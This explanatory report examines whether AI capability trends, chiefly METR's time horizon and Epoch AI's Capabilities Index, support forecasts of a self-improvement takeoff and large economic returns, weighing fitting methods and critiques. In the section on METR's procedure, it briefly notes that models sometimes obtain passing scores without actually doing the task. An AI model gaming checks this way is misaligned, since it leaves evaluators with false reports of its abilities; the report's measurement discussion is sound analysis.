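# Whether trends in AI capability support forecasts of takeoff and economic returns

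## What is extrapolated, and what is concluded from it

Capability extrapolation means fitting a curve to the past test results of AI models and extending it to estimate what later models will be able to do. Forecasters draw two conclusions from such curves. One is that AI will soon speed up its own development, and that this speed-up will compound until AI far exceeds human ability. The other is that AI will bring very large economic returns. Both conclusions rely on the same curves, but each also requires different assumptions, so evidence for one does not necessarily make the other more likely.

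### Benchmarks and trend lines

Forecasters extrapolate from scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models on identical work. A typical one holds some hundreds of programming or mathematics problems and a program that checks the answers. A benchmark is saturated once the best models get nearly everything right, because its scores no longer separate them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A trend over many years therefore needs a scale that outlasts any single benchmark. Forecasters mostly use two such scales, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

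METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. The time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024 on.

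A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to measure difficulty are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knew the code well would often need less time.

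The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Where the same models have taken several benchmarks, Epoch can work out which benchmarks are harder, and models score higher by doing better on the harder ones. Epoch AI explains that, as with IQ, a single score means nothing by itself but differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting a sudden acceleration in capabilities, such as one caused by automated AI research, as one of its uses. Forecasters therefore use the ECI both to extrapolate the trend in capabilities and to check whether it has begun to accelerate.

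### Self-improvement, takeoff and returns

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In a useful middle sense, it means that AI systems contribute to developing better AI systems, which in turn contribute more.

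Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, prefer to ask about a stricter condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. An AI company could have recursive self-improvement without self-sustaining acceleration if its models wrote nearly all of its code but its progress still slowed because each discovery was harder to make than the last.

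Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers describe it mainly by its speed. A fast takeoff would last months or a few years, and a slow one would last decades. Economic returns are what AI adds to revenue, profit, productivity or national output. These don't always rise together, since a company can have enormous revenue and no profit, and a cheap product can make its users more productive while its seller earns little.

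### The steps of the inference

The argument from a trend line to a takeoff has four steps:

- (1) The measured curve continues.
- (2) The score reflects ability on real work.
- (3) That ability speeds up AI research.
- (4) The speed-up compounds.

The argument for economic returns shares steps 1 and 2 and then goes another way:

- (3′) Firms adopt the ability.
- (4′) Adoption yields revenue, profit or output.

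Forecasts from the curve assume that it will continue, and the main support for this assumption is that past growth has been regular. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, extends the line from a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 to tasks that take a person a week by 2028, a month by 2029 and a year by 2031. These dates fit a doubling time of seven months if a week means 168 hours. If only working hours count, at 40 a week, the same curve reaches each mark more than a year sooner. If the doubling time is instead 3.5 months, which the explainer mentions as the possible pace since 2024, the wait is half as long. These choices move the dates by years, even when people agree on the data.

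Forecasts of this kind can also become outdated within weeks. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and guessed 24. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval running from 5.3 hours, roughly the previous model's horizon, to 66 hours, well above the 40 hours that Cotra had given as the 80th percentile for December.

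Even a perfectly regular curve supports neither conclusion unless the score reflects ability on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. Ability also varies greatly between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best software horizons ran to hours. To narrow the gap between its tasks and real work, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, one of which was to design a new evaluation of AI models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon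 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this result is also relevant to research speed.

AI is expected to speed up AI research because so much of that research is software engineering, the work on which the time horizon is mostly based. But researchers also need ideas worth testing and computing power to test them, so if they work ten times faster, the field speeds up by less than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates very roughly that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold to double the overall pace of progress. On Cotra's reading, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over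 the year before. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A takeoff in the sense that worries forecasters requires AI research to keep accelerating, so a one-time doubling of its speed would not be enough. Research keeps accelerating only if each gain in capability adds enough research to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next gain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Davidson took METR's assessment as strong evidence for the first claim and moderate evidence for the second. Even without continuing acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

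Adoption of AI may lag far behind its capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the capability of AI from its deployment, and both from the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap may come from wording, but framing a question differently while keeping the same definition can move answers by ten to 15 years, which is far too little to explain the whole gap. The respondents had not seen the models of the following three years, so the dates deserve less weight than the distance between them. Adoption also need not make anyone rich. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same AI model, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, and the gain then appears in output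 and prices, with little effect on profits.

### Takeoff without returns, and returns without takeoff

The arguments diverge after the second step, so either conclusion could be true while the other is false. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a takeoff might leave most of the economy unchanged. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Models might become superb at finding ways to train their successors more cheaply, each better at this than the last, but improve little at nursing, negotiation or running a warehouse. This feedback loop would run inside a few companies. Politics and regulation could also hold back deployment, even of models with broad abilities.

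It is easier to imagine economic returns growing without a takeoff. If models stopped improving tomorrow, firms that had not yet found a use for them could go on adopting them for years, and revenue and output could rise throughout. If a shortage of computing power for experiments held research back, so that models kept improving only at a steady rate, a bank could still use them to handle its paperwork.

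The two outcomes can still influence each other. Higher output can pay for more computing power and data, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and these may remove an obstacle to faster research. A takeoff in broad capabilities would also give firms far more to adopt. But each of these is a further causal claim that needs its own evidence.

### From Good's argument to a fitted date

The idea of a compounding takeoff is much older than the charts. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

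An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. He thought a machine of ordinary human intelligence would not repay its cost, but one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. In this account, the large returns depend on building a machine that would also set off the intelligence explosion.

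Good had no way to date the event. He called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and openly presented this as his opinion. Later writers worked on the logic of his argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", recast it as a question about growth rates, asking how much more intelligence a system gains by reinvesting the intelligence it has. Cunningham and colleagues make this question precise, and object to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or a necessary input runs short, machines can design better machines without causing an explosion.

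The current argument for takeoff dates it by extrapolating a measured trend. In a November 2026 essay, Cotra starts from the doubled pace at Anthropic and argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reads the evidence as pointing to full recursive self-improvement in under a year on a naive extrapolation, with no clear bottleneck.

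Economists who expect bottlenecks reply that research needs several inputs at once, so shortages of computing power, data or human judgement would soon limit what plentiful AI labour could achieve. Cunningham and colleagues are less definite. They roughly estimated, before METR's assessment, that the loop was gaining strength but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Davidson adds that doubling the pace without faster growth in computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck views, though computing power could still become the limit later.

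Critics of the measurements object to an earlier step, the assumption that the score reflects real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that large would undermine the date taken from the curve whether or not progress compounds, and it would weaken the case for both economic returns and a takeoff.

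## How capability trend lines are fitted and extended

To extend a capability trend, a forecaster needs to know how capable the best models are now and how fast that level has been rising. METR and Epoch AI estimate both from test results, and their estimates depend on which tasks and models they include and which curve they fit. Some of these choices barely affect the forecast, but others move it by a year or more.

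### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's procedure starts with how long tasks take people. The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, uses 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. In this group, finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

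Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. Such estimates supply the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later set, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley.

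The AI models then attempt the same tasks with the same instructions. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results, and launches six independent runs per task. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR staff also review suspicious runs, because models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to each model's results. If p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

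log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number a is higher for more capable models, and b is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are four to one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies that b is about 0.6. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would then complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Success declines gradually with task length, with no sharp drop at the horizon.

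METR's original method fits a separate slope b for each model. A later METR analysis used the same slope for all models, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version predicts unseen results better. A shared slope also fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so the two must double at the same rate. An 80% trend line parallel to the 50% line is then no extra evidence that progress is regular.

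### The line through successive models

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the number of doublings per year. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth in the results isn't built into the method. The slope for 2019 to 2025 corresponds to the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues reported.

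Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double and the line would shift upward with the same slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that differed between short and long tasks could still change the slope. This might have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that.

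The choice of tasks and starting year has a larger effect on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then compared the trends on the old and new sets.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks | Growth per year, January 2026 tasks |
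|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023, which is partly why the first row barely changes. In the other rows, the new tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The estimated horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the tasks, so differences between doubling times from different task sets can't be attributed to the models alone.

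The starting year matters even more. On the January tasks, a line fitted to models since 2023 gives 7-fold growth a year, while one fitted to models since 2024 gives 17-fold growth. The doubling time of "about four months" in many news reports comes from the trend since 2023, although some reports attribute it to METR's original chart.

### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026 the enlarged task set was almost too easy to measure the best models. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR needs tasks that a model often fails to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and few such tasks remained. METR had found that its error bars were usually about a factor of two in each direction, but they widened as models approached the top of the range. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the human times were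 also least reliable there.

Kinniment and colleagues raised this ceiling with the longer tasks in METR's update of 20 November. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

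The update also covered work that depends on judgement. Besides asking models to design evaluations, METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported. The 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on tasks with checkable answers and can't be assumed to hold for such work.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. This falls between the two figures METR had found in January, 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. The new figure supports the faster recent trend over the seven-month one. It doesn't show further acceleration during 2026, though the change of tasks would make a modest acceleration hard to see.

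### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI doesn't use human times. It rests on an equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that relates a model's score on a benchmark to three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, for example, a model with C = 1 scores 12%, one with C = 2.5 scores 73%, and one with C = 3 scores 88%.

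Epoch AI starts with only the benchmark scores and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that make the predicted scores best match the real ones. The paper's fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including only models tested on at least four. The fit can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmark, as long as a middling model shares an easy benchmark with the old one and a hard benchmark with the new one.

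The equation doesn't determine a unique scale, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by the same constant. The paper fixed the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then had an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It refits everything as new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if that model hasn't been retested.

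In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The record had risen by 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, or about 19 points a year. At 14 points a year, it would have reached only 167 or 168. A lead of six or seven points over the trend is notable, but two models can't establish a new slope.

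The two scales are roughly compatible. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's January figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversion comes from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons. Still, the underlying relationship is fairly close. In the Rosetta Stone paper, estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

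Summarizing each model with one number hides some differences between models. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on a software benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

### Breaks in the trend

Both scales show faster progress in recent years. Epoch AI has dated the break in the ECI to around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the change by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from a programming benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. This procedure penalises curves that match the past closely but predict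 badly.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines predicted those results best, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

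OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI. Either progress had already begun to speed up for other reasons, or there are too few record-setting models to date the break to within half a year. At about the same time, companies also spent more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, and the leading models passed through that range during 2024, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration on METR's chart.

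The cause of a break affects how long the new slope should last. If progress sped up because companies moved a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, the gain will fade once that share can't grow much further, and the older slope may return. If it sped up because reasoning models opened a line of research that keeps yielding improvements, the faster slope is the better guide. A forecaster who fits a line only to models since 2024 is in effect assuming the second explanation.

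### A worked extrapolation

To extend an exponential trend, divide the target by the current level, count the doublings, and multiply by the doubling time:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from March 2026, at about 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A common target is 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. That is about 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take about 3.4 doublings. The table uses a doubling time of 105 days, which is within the range of recent estimates, and one of seven months, the original long-run figure.

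| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Wait at 105 days per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 4.3 | 15 months (June 2027) | 30 months (September 2028) |
| 16 hours (estimate) | 3.4 | 12 months (March 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 55 hours (high end) | 1.6 | 5.5 months (about September 2026) | 11 months (February 2027) |

The dates span two years, and all of them are based on a perfectly exponential trend. Uncertainty about the starting horizon accounts for a gap of nine months at the faster pace and 19 months at the slower one, however distant the target is. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters more for distant targets. It separates the two estimates by 12 months for a working month and by 25 months for a working year of about 2,000 hours.

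Results since March provide a partial check on the two trend lines. From 16 hours in March, the faster line would reach about 80 hours in November 2026 and the slower one about 35. Faisal reports a horizon of about a work week, which is much closer to the slower line, but the same report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. These figures don't conflict, because the March and November horizons come from different sets of tasks. A forecaster should take the starting level and the slope from the same set. From a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, reaching a working month would take 2.1 doublings. That would happen in mid-2027 with a 3.6-month doubling time, or in early 2028 with a seven-month one.

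Kwa and colleagues expected the same milestone between late 2028 and early 2031. Extending their central estimates, a 50-minute horizon in early 2025 that doubles every seven months, gives a date in the second half of 2029. The new extrapolation puts the milestone one and a half to just over two years earlier than that, largely because horizons grew faster in 2025 and 2026 than the long-run trend implied.

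### Exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line. Growth faster than exponential bends upward, and growth that approaches a limit flattens out. An exponential curve fits Kwa and colleagues' data for 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a levelling-off curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one the data can't show where the limit is.

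Growth with a limit is usually modeled with a logistic curve, L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost equal to the exponential L · e^(k(t − t₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so any number of ceilings fit the early data equally well. The curve is only 10% below the exponential at a tenth of its ceiling, and 50% below at half its ceiling. When error bars are a factor of two in each direction, no single AI model's result would reveal the bend before the halfway point, though results from several successive models might.

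Faster-than-exponential growth is just as hard to recognise early. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three take 10.8 months. With a steady four-month doubling time they would take 12, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. Ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 40 months. A real process would reach some limit before that, but the first year's data would not show where.

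*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed the January task set with Bayesian methods and found that four shapes fitted the data equally well, including a straight line, an upward-bending curve and one that levels off. Their forecasts differ widely. The straight line's 95% interval for when AI will reach tasks that would take a person 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033, while a quadratic curve's is July 2028 to March 2032. Epoch AI also found that several curves predicted nearly as well as its best one, so its evidence for an acceleration doesn't establish the current growth rate.

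In METR's January figures, doubling times shorten as the starting year moves later. Either an upward-bending curve or a single break in 2024 followed by steady growth would produce this pattern, but only the curve implies that doubling times will keep shrinking. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026, which is no shorter than the roughly three months METR found in January for models since 2024. This slightly favours a single break, though the results come from different task sets, which limits the comparison.

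## Doubts about the scale, the tasks and the shape of the curve

AI progress can look steady, explosive or nearly finished, depending partly on the units a forecaster uses to plot it. Benchmarks rank models well but are a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. A student who gets 90% on an exam probably knows more than one who gets 60%, but not one and a half times as much, and the last ten points may have taken more learning than the first 50.

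### One trend on three scales

The table shows hypothetical leading models that gain 14 ECI points a year, the recent rate. The third column grows exponentially with the index, doubling every five points, roughly as METR's time horizon does. The last column shows the score on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 137, where every seven points multiply the odds of success by 2.7.

| Year | ECI | Exponential of the ECI | Benchmark score |
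|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 144 | 7 | 73% |
| 2 | 158 | 49 | 95% |
| 3 | 172 | 338 | 99% |

Every column ranks the models in the same order, but the pattern of yearly gains differs. The gain on the index is always 14 points, while in the third column it grows from 6 to 42 to 289, and in the last it shrinks from 46 percentage points to 22 to 4. The ranking gives no reason to prefer one column over the others. The ECI has equal intervals only because Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same mathematical form. Other S-curves fit benchmark data about as well and would stretch some gaps and shrink others, although the broad trend would look much the same.

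The time horizon may not avoid this problem, even though hours are a real unit with a real zero. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If hours of task length measured capability directly, the gap between these two releases would be larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and no ability at all. Measured in doublings, the step is a more believable 1.3, compared with 12 to 15 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. But doublings are unequal too, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

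People may also need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. If so, the exponential growth in models' time horizons partly reflects how people work. On METR's tasks, a model that solves another 6% of the set roughly doubles its time horizon, so steady growth in the share of tasks solved produces exponential growth in the horizon.

A change of scale doesn't affect which model is ahead, or the date on which a model first passed a given test. It can affect a forecast date, because a straight line fitted to hours gives a much later date for a one-month task than a straight line fitted to doublings. Converting an already fitted curve from hours to doublings leaves its dates unchanged. So far, the straight line in doublings has fit past data better. Statements such as "twice as capable" depend entirely on the scale, and so do claims of gradual acceleration, because a different scale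 can turn the acceleration into a straight line.

A sudden break in a trend is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. If the new scale is a smooth function of the old one, the ratio between the slopes just before and just after the break stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If both scales were smooth functions of the same underlying quantity, they would break on the same date and by the same ratio. Either the data are too sparse to measure the breaks well, or the two scales measure somewhat different things.

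The scales may also be uneven where one kind of test gives way to another. METR's original set joins very short, single-step tasks to longer ones, and measured progress speeds up at about the point where models run out of short tasks. The benchmarks in the ECI changed at about the same time. Those released since 2024 separate models roughly 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The change in tests could therefore have produced the acceleration on both scales. The faster slope has lasted, but that doesn't rule this out, because tests that separate models more sharply will keep showing larger gains for as long as models are in the range they measure.

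This doubt matters more for forecasting takeoff than for dating a milestone. A forecaster can use the slope on the long tasks to estimate when models will complete month-long tasks, whether or not the 2024 break is real. But the break is evidence that AI progress can speed up abruptly only if it is real.

### What the tasks leave out

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the time-horizon paper, described in METR's January note how much the results depend on the choice of self-contained, automatically scored software tasks. The same method gave similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require reading the screen, largely because models perceive images poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings. If visual horizons grow as fast as software horizons, they will trail by about two years at a four-month doubling time and by three to four years at a seven-month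 one.

The way METR picks tasks may also bias the results. Its researchers mostly build tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, and AI companies can train on tasks that a program can grade. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the measure, argues more generally that nobody can write an automatic test without already knowing what a solution looks like, and that many research problems are hard precisely because nobody knows that. It makes an exception for some famous open problems in mathematics, where the criteria for a solution are known in advance.

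The essay also questions whether time can measure difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to call the voyage three-fifths as hard as the discovery. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* raises a related problem with METR's tasks. The short ones tend to be simple, such as a web search, while the long ones need specialised knowledge of machine learning, so the horizon measures knowledge and problem-solving as well as length.

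Readers of the first essay replied that the trend is an observed pattern and doesn't need a theory of what makes tasks difficult. Language models gain many useful skills as they get better at predicting text, and researchers relied on that relationship before anyone could explain it. This is a fair defence of extending the trend to similar software tasks, but it gives much less support for extending it to choosing a research direction or running a company. METR has found exponential growth in other fields too, but at different rates.

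Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, an article in the online publication Transformer, criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks, and the original paper used 286 successful attempts on the 97 tasks in its main group, about three per task. METR paid participants by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest, so most earned more by working slowly. In recordings of 50 attempts, people working on tasks of five to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, the staff who maintained it were five to 18 times faster than the outsiders.

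That last figure matters more for the takeoff argument than for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, which can reasonably compare AI with a newcomer. The takeoff argument requires a comparison with experienced staff at AI companies, who know their code. If they are five to 18 times faster than METR's outsiders on long tasks too, a model's horizon relative to them is two to four doublings shorter. At a four-month doubling time, that would delay any milestone by nine to 17 months.

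*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* replies that the slope matters far more than the level for long-range forecasts. Witkin answers that the errors probably vary with task length. Expertise may save little time on a two-minute task and a great deal on a two-day one, so METR may have overstated the length of its long tasks the most.

This effect is larger when the trend is measured over a shorter part of the chart. Suppose the recorded times are right for tasks of up to an hour, but four times too long for 16-hour tasks, an error of two doublings. The original tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so the error would barely change the long-run trend. But leading models went from tasks of about 50 minutes in early 2025 to 16 hours in March 2026, which is only 4.3 doublings. Removing two of them would lengthen the doubling time from about three months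 to nearly six. The early dates for takeoff rely on this recent trend, which the error would therefore affect much more than the trend since 2019.

Kwa also concedes, crediting Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. Witkin expects the uncertainty from so few timed attempts to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%. But that calculation covers random variation between people and can't correct for having recruited the wrong people.

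Witkin also presents evidence about how realistic the tasks are and whether models had already seen them. METR rated its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as changing surroundings or mistakes with serious consequences, and no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. This lowers the curve but perhaps not its slope, because METR found similar trends on messy and tidy tasks. Witkin also matched 35 groups of tasks with METR's ratings of how likely models were to have seen them in training. Eleven groups had published solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. Memorised answers would raise some scores and not others, which could distort the slope as well.

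The small number of tasks is a problem even without memorisation. During 2025 the leading models' horizons passed through the range from one to four hours, in which the original set had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes were enough to change a model's horizon noticeably. METR had published short descriptions of the tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. An AI company could have raised its models' measured horizons by training on similar problems, even without intending to, since it has commercial reasons to improve at such work. The overall trend is more reliable because it covers six years and many models. Dropping the shortest tasks leaves almost the same relation between task length and success, though with more scatter.

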